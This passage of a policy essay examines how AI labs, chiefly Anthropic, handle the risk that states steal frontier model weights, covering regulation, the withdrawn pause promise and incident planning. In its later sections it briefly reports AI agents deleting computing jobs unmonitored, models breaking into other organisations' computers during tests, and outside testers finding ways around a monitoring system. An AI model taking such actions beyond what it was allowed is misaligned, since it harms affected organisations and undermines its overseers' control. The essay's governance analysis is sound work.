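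California's reporting rules leave a larger gap. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts in itself as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An intelligence service could copy a model and use it for spying without injuring anyone, and the lab would then have no duty to report the theft under this provision.

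New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025 that would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Even the original ban applied only to deployment, so a lab could have trained a model it couldn't secure and kept it in-house.

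### The European Union

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it, and xAI has signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the act.

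Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. A lab whose leaders warn about Chinese espionage would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect state attackers. But the Code doesn't specify how capable an attacker the lab must be able to stop, and it lets the lab phase in protections as a model becomes more capable. It also exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download the weights of a more capable one, which makes sense because stealing the exempt model would add little to what attackers can already get.

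The EU's reporting rule is much better suited to espionage than California's. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights out of its systems, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must do so within five days of learning of the breach, even if nobody has been hurt, but a theft the lab never notices will go unreported.

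The Code also comes closest to forbidding the training of a model that a state could steal. Signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable, including the risks from theft. A lab that expected a theft to be likely and catastrophic would have to improve its security or stop. But the lab makes this judgement itself, at least at first, and can decide that a high chance of theft is acceptable if it expects that the thief would catch up within months anyway.

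The laws have one advantage over OpenAI's Critical rule because they apply to models above a certain amount of training compute, which a lab can estimate before it starts training. Lawmakers could use the same threshold to require labs to have protection against theft by states ready before the weights exist.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor could ask whether a lab's weights are safe from a foreign state, and a bad answer might embarrass the lab into improving its security. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company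 that trained a model it couldn't secure would not be breaking the law.

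## Whether a promise to stop may be conditional or withdrawn

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever it could not protect them well enough. It loosened the promise in 2024 and 2025 and withdrew it in February 2026. Critics call this a breach of faith, while defenders think the promise had become harmful to keep. The two sides also disagree about how much the original wording committed Anthropic to do.

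### The promise of 2023 and its escape clause

Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes. The first version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on biosafety levels, and required higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment was unilateral, meaning Anthropic said it would keep it whatever its competitors did.

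The safeguards included protecting model weights. At ASL-3, Anthropic meant to make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for state attackers. So even the original promise didn't require Anthropic to keep out a determined state at that level. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it reached them.

The policy also had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if Anthropic's AI could help defend against it. Anthropic would consult governments first, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

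### How the promise loosened

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but widened the exception, which no longer required an emergency. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The policy allowed this on the grounds that doing so would add little to the overall risk. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

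This clause made the argument from replaceability part of the policy. Careless competitors are much more common than rogue states on the brink of catastrophe, so from 2024 the promise depended heavily on what rivals did.

Anthropic also clarified that ASL-3 had to stop criminal groups, but not state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. In March 2025 it made the policy stricter by requiring models that could dramatically speed up AI research to have, at a minimum, security against theft by state-level attackers. This was the closest Anthropic came to promising what the containment argument requires.

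Anthropic's next change instead narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. It came on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released its first model under ASL-3. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change also removed the requirement to protect against any other insider a state had compromised, and against sophisticated insiders working alone.

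Anthropic called this a minor revision. It said the main danger at ASL-3 was that many people would get help with chemical or biological weapons from an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to happen through jailbreaks than through theft. It added that only a few employees could steal the weights. The reasoning is plausible for that danger, but a single insider could give a state the model. Given the timing, outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because the standard was wrong or because the company was about to miss it.

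### What version 3 put in place of the promise

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite of 24 February as a response to three difficulties. Its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, because models could pass quick tests of biological knowledge but no one could show that they were dangerous. Washington had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models, a point for which Anthropic cited RAND's sentence about SL5. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

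RAND's sentence gives the change limited support, because it described the situation in 2024 and Anthropic had never said that its next level would require SL5. The company withdrew the promise before working out what keeping it would require.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it puts security against states among the industry recommendations. It recommends that a developer of AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research be able to argue strongly that theft won't make anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", and says of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following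 them unilaterally".

The recommended security level, SL4, may be too low to achieve the recommendation's aim. It is meant to stop only the standard operations of leading states, and a model that could automate AI research is a likely target for a top-priority operation.

Anthropic also says that developers should protect their weights from the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Those bound by one need not be "treated as threats to each other's model weights". If OpenAI and Anthropic both had to follow the same enforceable rules, neither would need expensive defences against the other, because a thief that followed the rules would add little danger.

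The clause is riskier if the other party is a state. A government that joins a safety regime and then steals a model gives good reason to doubt that it will follow the regime's other rules. Agreements between states can also collapse much faster than a lab can build secure data centres, so a lab that relaxed its defences because China had signed a treaty might need years to restore them if China withdrew. The policy also covers only catastrophes, so a government could obey every rule in the regime and still use a stolen model to find dissidents.

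### What Anthropic must still do

Appendix A of the current policy contains conditional commitments, which bind Anthropic only in stated circumstances. Two of them can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must be able to argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it can, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
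- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does.

Anthropic has also committed to making a significant effort to match any much better safeguard that a competitor has introduced, if Anthropic could afford it too, but it doesn't have to delay a model to do so.

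A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it sees AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, or expects them to, plausibly because of automated research. For example, if a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind a model by nine, a year at twice the rate would multiply it by 81. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes.

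This became a practical question in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, and together they suggest that Anthropic expects a highly capable model soon.

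Even so, neither commitment to delay seems to apply. American labs are so close together that clear evidence of a safe lead is unlikely. The condition about competitors' safeguards also seems unmet, since security reviews reportedly put OpenAI at or just below SL3. Appendix A requires no delay when rivals are close behind and not known to be secure, as Anthropic's are.

The old promise might not have stopped Anthropic either. Under the March 2025 rule, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have needed security against states, which Anthropic reportedly lacks. But with a close rival no better protected, Anthropic could probably have used the wider escape clause. Still, the old promise required Anthropic to stop unless it publicly invoked an exception, whereas the rewritten one lets it go ahead unless an unusual set of conditions holds.

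A procedural safeguard remains. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether the risks are acceptable. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The trust is meant to represent the public's long-term interests rather than the investors'. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

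This makes it harder to quietly use the excuse that "others are doing it too". But these are all Anthropic's own bodies, and the trust may be weaker than it looks. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's reading of the company's share prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering revising the conditions again, this time to keep people in control of frontier development.

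### A promise, a plan and a prediction

A lab that says "we will reach SL4 by June" might be predicting, announcing a plan or making a promise. If a prediction fails, the lab was mistaken. The lab may change a plan when it finds a good reason. A promise gives somebody else a claim on the lab, so the lab can't release itself just by changing its mind.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains that claim in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thinks promises matter because people want to be assured about what others will do. Suppose Ann deliberately leads Ben to expect she will do something. She knows he wants to be sure of it, she acts in order to assure him, and both of them understand all this. Ann must then do it unless Ben releases her or she has some special justification. Ben doesn't have to show that he has lost money or changed his plans.

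Scanlon has a separate principle for losses. If Ann has led Ben to expect something, even carelessly, and he will suffer a significant loss if it doesn't happen, she must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning may be enough. So someone who announces a plan may owe others a warning when it changes, while someone who makes a promise normally has to keep it.

Anthropic's current safety goals are plans in this sense. The company calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports finishing one goal almost three months early. The goal was to automate the search for ways around its models' safeguards, and to do at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them.

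The earlier policy looks much more like a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. A company seems to have little reason to publish that sentence except to assure people.

Anthropic's best reply is that it always reserved the right to revise the policy. Someone who says "I promise to come on Friday, but I may withdraw this promise on Thursday" hasn't given much assurance. But readers could reasonably think that the power to revise was for improving the policy as the science advanced. The policy already had an escape clause in case competitors were careless, which required Anthropic to speak openly about the danger and lobby for regulation. If Anthropic could drop the commitment for the same reason just by publishing a new version, those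 duties hardly constrained it.

Nobody could release Anthropic from the promise, either. Ben can release Ann by telling her not to bother, but a promise to the public has no single recipient who could do that. Anthropic's board approved the new version, but a board can't release its own company from a promise to other people. Anthropic therefore needs a special justification, most naturally that keeping the promise would have harmed the people it was meant to protect.

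Making a promise conditional from the start is less troubling than withdrawing it later. If Ann promises to lend Ben her car provided she is home by six, and a train strike delays her until eight, she has not broken her promise. She would be at fault if she had stayed out on purpose, or if Ben had to take her word for when she got home. Both problems can arise for a lab, because its own speed may make rivals careless and it usually judges for itself whether the condition holds.

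In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a weak conditional commitment because the condition is the company's own belief, so Anthropic could keep its word and never stop as long as it remained optimistic.

### Karnofsky's defence of the change

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led much of the work on version 3, defended it in a personal post on the forum LessWrong in February 2026. He had earlier been a prominent advocate of "if-then" commitments, which require particular safeguards once a model acquires particular abilities. He accepted that many people thought Anthropic had made an unconditional commitment to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had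 warned in the text that it might do so if competitors didn't adopt similar commitments.

His main argument is about incentives inside a lab. A strict requirement works well when it is difficult but achievable. The ASL-3 rules on misuse, for instance, led Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons. But he thinks a requirement that may be out of reach distorts the work, because it gives staff a reason to define the safeguard as something the company can achieve, rather than do whatever reduces the danger most.

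The revision of May 2025 fits this account well, since Anthropic narrowed a security standard just before having to meet it. But the episode also suggests a different remedy, which is to keep the promise to stop and give an outside body the power to approve changes. A lab has the strongest incentive to weaken a requirement when it can rewrite the requirement it has to meet, and outside approval would have reduced that incentive.

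Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one lab would do much good if the others carried on. Anthropic makes the same argument in its current policy. If a careful developer stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. In Scanlon's terms this could be a special justification, because people who feared a catastrophe wouldn't want Anthropic to keep a promise that made one more likely.

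The argument depends on a forecast, though, and Anthropic conceded that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". Withdrawing early was more honest than waiting until the promise was about to bind, but it meant giving up the promise because of what rivals might do. A pause does much more good if the leading lab makes it than if a follower does, as in the earlier example with unequal leads. Appendix A accordingly requires more of Anthropic when it leads, but only if there is clear evidence that no rival will have a similar model soon. A lab six months ahead might not meet that condition, although its restraint could still achieve a good deal.

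Anthropic's later conduct also weakens the claim that it couldn't promise anything unilaterally. When Amodei announced the training delay, he explained that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The Associated Press reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. No incident forced the decision, and nothing in Appendix A appears to have required it. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

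Defenders of version 3 can fairly say that Anthropic stopped, at least briefly, without a binding promise to do so. In April 2026 it had said explicitly that it was free to pause whenever it thought fit. But its employees and the public had no assurance that it would, and they still have no assurance that it will pause again.

### Who relied on the promise

In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode says that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei answered by listing sacrifices the company had made, including its support for California's SB 53, its strict filters on biology, the delayed release of Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices.

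Amodei's list helps predict what the company will do, because a company that has often given up revenue for safety is more likely to do so again. But the list doesn't answer the complaint about a promise, just as a man who fails to repay a loan can't answer his creditor by listing his gifts to charity.

The complaint is more serious if people acted on the promise, and employees are the most likely to have done so. Amodei describes recruits drawn by responsible practices. He doesn't name the pause commitment, but it was one of the best-known differences between Anthropic and other labs. Suppose an engineer turned down OpenAI in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to stop if its security fell behind, and her work then helped Anthropic reach the frontier. She could resign after the February 2026 announcement, but she couldn't take back two years of work on models she might not have agreed to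 build without the promise.

Governments may also have relied on Anthropic's promise. Anthropic says it hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that laws would follow. It notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the ideas helped shape the rules in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators who believed that labs were already prepared to stop voluntarily had less reason to insist on a legal power to stop them. This effect is plausible, but showing that it happened would take evidence from the legislators. SB 53 and the RAISE Act might well have been no stronger without the promise.

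Most of the people a theft would endanger had never heard of the promise, so they didn't rely on it. On Scanlon's account, Anthropic hadn't promised them anything, because a promise requires the other person to know about the assurance. They may still have the complaint from the consent argument, that the lab puts them at risk without their agreement. Anthropic had a duty to take that into account before it published any policy, and withdrawing one didn't end the duty.

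Few of those who did rely on the promise could enforce it. Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, American courts sometimes enforce a promise if the promiser should have expected people to act on it, and someone did so and would otherwise suffer an injustice. Such a claim would be weak if it were based on a voluntary policy that the company had reserved the right to change and had addressed to nobody in particular. SB 53 doesn't make the promise enforceable either, because Anthropic complies with that law by publishing a separate framework. Calvin complains that this framework places no binding limits on models that Anthropic uses only in-house.

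The charge of bad faith is too strong for this evidence. Anthropic announced the change openly, gave reasons and made it before the higher safeguards were due. But it had described the policy as a commitment, so it owed more than the notice that would have been enough for changing a plan.

### Four forms of commitment compared

A lab that wants to promise something about theft can choose among at least four forms.

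| Form of commitment | Can the lab keep it? | Can outsiders check it? | What does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | Yes, by not training, but a long wait could cost it its place at the frontier | Partly, if inspectors can see its security and its tests | It removes one target for thieves |
| Conditional on rivals' safeguards | Easily, because the condition rarely holds | Hardly, because they need evidence about every rival | Little, until all the close rivals are careful |
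| Conditional on having a lead | Yes, because the duty ends when the lead does | Poorly, because rivals hide unreleased models | It can buy time where restraint helps most |
| Disclosure only | Yes, at modest cost | They can see that a report exists, but need access to confirm it | It informs other people, who may or may not act |

A promise to stop that binds a lab only if all its rivals show they have strong safeguards gets weaker as the number of rivals grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four close rivals has an independent 70 per cent chance of showing this. The chance that all four do so is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, which leaves a 76 per cent chance that at least one fails and frees the lab from its promise. Such promises can also deadlock. If every lab promises to be careful once the others have shown that they are, each can wait for the others without breaking its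 promise.

Labs could avoid the deadlock by making their promises take effect together. Some American states have agreed to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of electoral votes have joined, so no state has to go first. Labs could sign a promise to reach SL4 before training models above a given threshold. The promise would bind them once every major lab had signed. They would need inspectors to confirm compliance, and legal protection against antitrust claims.

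If a lab promises to delay only while it has a significant lead, the size of its lead limits the delay. A lab that is nine months ahead, considers three months a significant lead and makes no progress while it waits will delay for at most six months. Theft can also end the duty to delay, because the lab loses its lead if a competitor gets its weights. A lab can therefore escape a promise to improve its security by failing to protect its model. A minimum delay that applied even after a theft would reduce this problem.

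Disclosure is the easiest of the four to keep, and Anthropic's version is stricter than it might be. The company must admit when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. It must also get an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. METR has already made some use of this openness. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports while agreeing that the risk was low. But a lab can disclose that a state could steal its next model, explain why it is going ahead and still keep this commitment in full.

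Only a unilateral commitment obliges a lab to stop when its rivals are close and careless, which is the situation Anthropic describes. The one Anthropic abandoned was hard to keep partly because it had no time limit. If the necessary safeguards took four years, a lab without a usable exception would have had to wait that long. A lab could instead promise to hold back any model above a certain threshold for up to three months while it improved its security, whatever its rivals did. Such a promise wouldn't defeat the purpose of the lab in the self-defeat argument's example, which could wait up to 3.6 months.

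Outsiders could check a limited promise to stop fairly easily if it were triggered by something they could observe. Anthropic found that thresholds based on dangerous abilities were often ambiguous, and a lab that judges its own model can avoid stopping by deciding that the model hasn't crossed one. Training compute is a cruder trigger, but an inspector inside the lab could confirm the amount used and the date training began. A three-month pause would be too short to build the defences that SL5 requires. It might be long enough to tightly limit outgoing data or remove many employees' access to the weights, and a lab that had promised the pause in advance could not cut it short when a competitor announced a new model.

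## What a lab owes if it goes ahead

A lab that is right to take a risk still has duties to the people who bear it. The Supreme Court of Minnesota applied a similar idea in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). During a violent storm, a ship's crew kept their vessel tied to a private dock and replaced the ropes as they wore out. They saved the ship, but it battered the dock. The court thought the crew had acted sensibly, but still made the shipowner pay for the damage.

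A lab that goes ahead has to reduce the danger beforehand and warn people about it, as well as pay afterwards, because a stolen model could do harm that no money would repair. A lab that was wrong to build the model owes at least as much as one that was right to, so people who disagree about building it can still agree on most of what should follow. The lab should raise its security as its models improve, leave less to steal, tell the public how far its security falls short, seek government help and binding rules, prepare for a theft, and repair the harm if one happens.

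### Raising security as models improve

A lab that can't stop a determined state from stealing its models can still keep its defences from falling further behind the models' abilities. It should strengthen its defences before each large increase in dangerous abilities, and delay training if the defences aren't ready. It can do much of this alone, because it sets the schedules for both security and training.

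Anthropic publishes part of its schedule in its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also wants central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, and would use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it was building more of its own.

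The July date may be too late. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams, in fields that include weapons development and AI itself, as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the biggest security goal has the latest deadline, in July. Anthropic has decided to delay its next training run until January, which helps, but a delay of about six weeks doesn't cover a gap of several months.

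Anthropic has also experimented with much stricter security. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old targets, the company planned a small-scale trial of isolated networks, with a few limited remote connections and matching physical protection. In May it postponed the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements, and said it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

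Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of this goal, although it had not focused on physical protection. Its change of priorities may have been sensible, since an isolated network is of limited use to a lab that still lacks more basic defences. But the draft SL5 standard depends on both isolated networks and secure buildings, so the prototype is only an early step. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's own assessment of it.

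A lab might object that its security can never catch up with attackers. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, lists three reasons Anthropic gives for expecting theft to become harder to prevent. New computing sites give attackers more ways in, and some are less well protected than others. Models improve faster than defences, which makes attackers more capable. And as labs block distillation and check their customers more strictly, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

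If Anthropic is right, a lab that strictly matched security to capability might have to stop training altogether. The duty to match them is less demanding if it applies mainly to models whose theft would do lasting harm, because the lab could keep improving its other models. The lab also controls the first of Anthropic's three trends, because it decides how many sites will hold its weights.

### Leaving less to steal

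Each extra copy of the weights gives a thief another target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each site holding a copy has an independent 5 per cent chance of having it stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 5 per cent with one site, 19 per cent with four and 40 per cent with ten. Real sites often share software and may fail together, so closing some of them would help less than these figures suggest.

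A lab can keep a model's weights at fewer sites, delete versions it no longer needs and give fewer people access. According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), a second employee must approve each request for access to the weights, staff with special privileges on the cloud systems must log in again every hour, and technical controls stop anyone from saving the weights outside approved storage. In 2024 Anthropic also planned research tools that would let staff work on a model without direct access to its weights.

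Commercial success gives a lab more to protect. In February, Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also had versions of its models that refuse fewer requests, for national security users. In August it disclosed "Model 2", an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). Research may require these versions, but each is another set of files to protect.

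A lab can also delay training a model in the most dangerous skills. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state has a 5 per cent chance of stealing a model in any month, and the model has a dangerous skill for ten months before its replacement arrives. The state then has about a 40 per cent chance of stealing the model with that skill. If the lab adds the skill only for the last four months, the chance falls to about 19 per cent.

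Keeping such skills out of the version on general sale would also help, but Anthropic didn't do this with Mythos 5. As rud.is points out, the widely available Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5. Anthropic runs broader filters around Fable 5 to restrict customers, but a thief who copied the weights from a machine serving it would have Mythos 5.

Labs can fairly reply that dangerous skills are hard to separate from useful ones. A model that finds flaws in software so that programmers can repair them can also find flaws to attack. A capable thief could also retrain a stolen model to restore a missing skill. Keeping the dangerous skills in a separate model would therefore mainly delay a state with good researchers and plenty of chips, though it might stop a weaker one. A lab would have to weigh that benefit against the expense of maintaining two models and losing some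 useful abilities in the one it sells.

### Telling the public how far security falls short

People can't protect themselves from a danger, or press their governments to act on it, if they don't know about it. A lab should therefore tell the public which attackers it expects to stop, which it doesn't, and why it is going ahead anyway. It can disclose this without anyone's permission.

Anthropic does the first two fairly well in its Risk Reports. In February it wrote that its protection did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or around ten non-state groups with resources like a state's. It said the protection also did not cover insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. In August it added that no frontier developer could yet stop the most capable of these attackers.

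Anthropic's reports disclose that its defences aren't designed to stop a leading state from stealing a model, but not how likely it thinks such a theft is or how much harm it expects. The company says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers". That may be true by number, but the exceptions are the attackers most likely to succeed. It also doesn't separately rate the danger that a state will steal a model. The four dangers it rated in February were sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

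Anthropic has shown that a lab can publish embarrassing facts and survive. In August it revealed that for 11 months about 50,000 contractors had used its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of the company's risk reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic had disclosed alarming things it could have kept to itself.

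A lab may worry that admitting weakness helps attackers, but how much it helps depends on how detailed the admission is. A leading intelligence service can test the lab's defences itself, so it learns little from a statement that the lab can't stop it, though it would learn a great deal from a list of the machines where one employee can copy files alone. Even a general admission might encourage a less capable state to try, if it had assumed the weights were out of reach.

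The lab can reduce the risk that disclosure helps attackers by giving the public less detail than it gives independent experts. The public needs to know the level of protection and the date by which the lab expects to improve it. Independent experts can examine the details in confidence, and the lab can publish a flaw once it has repaired it. In early 2026 someone from METR spent three weeks looking for ways around Anthropic's system for monitoring its own models and found several new ones. Anthropic repaired some of them, reported the exercise and withheld the details of the rest.

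Redactions protect less against a state than they seem to. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on access to weights and blacks out caveats on six of them, without showing which six. Yet under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports, and the company shares its unredacted roadmap with all full-time staff. A state that had recruited one of these employees could read the missing passages. The redactions work better against criminals, but they also prevent critics from seeing the details.

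Outside review is important, but Anthropic requires it only in some cases. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at other times. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust didn't request one for the August report, and thinks it should next time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) accepted Anthropic's presentation of the evidence but objected that the company's argument overlooked a large acceleration of research before full automation. A review of Anthropic's protection against theft by states could be just as useful.

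### Asking for help and supporting binding rules

Some of what a lab needs to resist a state can come only from a government. The lab should ask for this help and specify which warnings, staff checks or protected sites it needs, by when and at what cost. It can start with help that gives officials no control over its models, such as warnings about planned attacks. It should also support laws that hold its competitors to the same standard, because a thief can steal from whichever lab is least secure.

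In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) makes a useful proposal about reporting, which is that the law should treat any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. California's definition covers such copying only if somebody dies or is injured. In its roadmap, the company also promises a proposal on independent evaluators by 15 December 2026 and one on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. Neither is mainly about protecting weights from states, although evaluators working inside a lab could report on that too.

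Both requests can be self-serving. Taxpayers might pay to protect a private company's product, and expensive security rules might keep smaller competitors out of the market. A government could address these problems by charging labs for its help and applying the rules only to developers of the most dangerous models. Anthropic's framework uses a spending threshold of $1 billion a year on AI research, which would spare small companies but could miss one that built a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on what models can do may make sense later.

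### Preparing for a theft

A lab that thinks its weights might be stolen should be able to notice the theft and know what to do next. It can write a plan, practise it, and agree in advance whom to call. In 2024 Anthropic planned to install decoys, including fake model weights, to catch intruders. No honest employee has a reason to open a fake file, so an alarm that someone has opened one is stronger evidence of a breach than a small rise in network traffic.

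Anthropic's recent record suggests that labs respond to problems faster than they discover them. When Anthropic learned in April 2026 that contractors had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, it ended the access within 90 minutes. By then, according to rud.is, the contractors had been able to access the model for about two weeks. In another case, AI agents that Anthropic wasn't monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company found out because the jobs had disappeared.

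Anthropic took even longer to discover that its own models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, the earliest break-in happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. These failures concerned how models were used and how they behaved, and Anthropic may watch its weight files more closely. But a spy would try harder to avoid notice than these models did.

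Planning for a theft may make a lab more willing to risk one, as a driver with good insurance may take less care. Managers may be tempted to present a response plan as a substitute for better security. A lab can guard against this by keeping separate budgets for prevention and response. Refusing to plan would leave the people endangered by a theft worse off if security failed.

### The first day after an alarm

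In a hypothetical case, an alarm goes off at a lab at 2 a.m. because somebody has opened a fake set of weights. The logs show that slightly more data than usual has been leaving the same network for 12 days, about 1.5 terabytes in all, compared with 2 terabytes for the real weights.

The lab first has to decide whether to stop the intruder or keep watching. Investigators sometimes watch because an intruder who notices them may destroy evidence or switch to another way in. Here the copy is probably incomplete, and three-quarters of a model is much less useful than the whole, so the lab should cut off the outgoing traffic within the hour. If all 2 terabytes had already gone, watching for a few hours would do less harm, provided that the intruder couldn't reach other models. In either case, the staff involved should use phones and accounts outside the company's network, since the intruder may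 be reading its messages.

The lab should tell its chief executive and the government by the sixth hour. In the United States, it would call the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Although it can't yet prove that a state was responsible, or even that the data was part of the model, it should call and say how sure it is, because the agencies may recognise the intruder's methods and a confidential false alarm does little harm. It should also warn the cloud company or supplier whose systems the intruder used.

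By the end of the day it should warn the other frontier labs, which may have the same weakness. A disclosure by one lab can prompt another to check its own systems, as seems to have happened in July 2026. According to Casar's letter, Anthropic began to review its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, and found break-ins by its own models. If OpenAI had said nothing, Anthropic might have taken much longer to look.

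### The following weeks

Suppose the investigators conclude after three days that the missing half-terabyte had already left in an earlier transfer, so the thief probably has the whole model. Unlike most victims of espionage, the lab still has what the thief took, and it can run its own copy to find out what the thief will be able to do.

If the model is good at hacking, the lab should use it to search widely used software for flaws and report them to the people who can fix them. Anthropic did something similar with Project Glasswing, which it set up to help secure critical software before widely releasing its strongest hacking model. Meanwhile, electricity companies and hospitals could install overdue updates, search for intruders and disconnect equipment that doesn't need to be online. If a thief needs ten days to get the model running and prepare an attack, warning defenders of the theft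 on the third day gives them a week to act.

The people most endangered by a theft may live abroad. If the likely thief is China, for example, the lab has reason to warn Taiwan's government and groups that support Chinese dissidents. American officials might ask the lab to keep quiet while they trace the intruders or protect an informant. The lab should accept a short delay for a specific reason, and should agree with the American government beforehand on how long a delay can last. Otherwise each extension will look reasonable, and the people at risk may never be warned.

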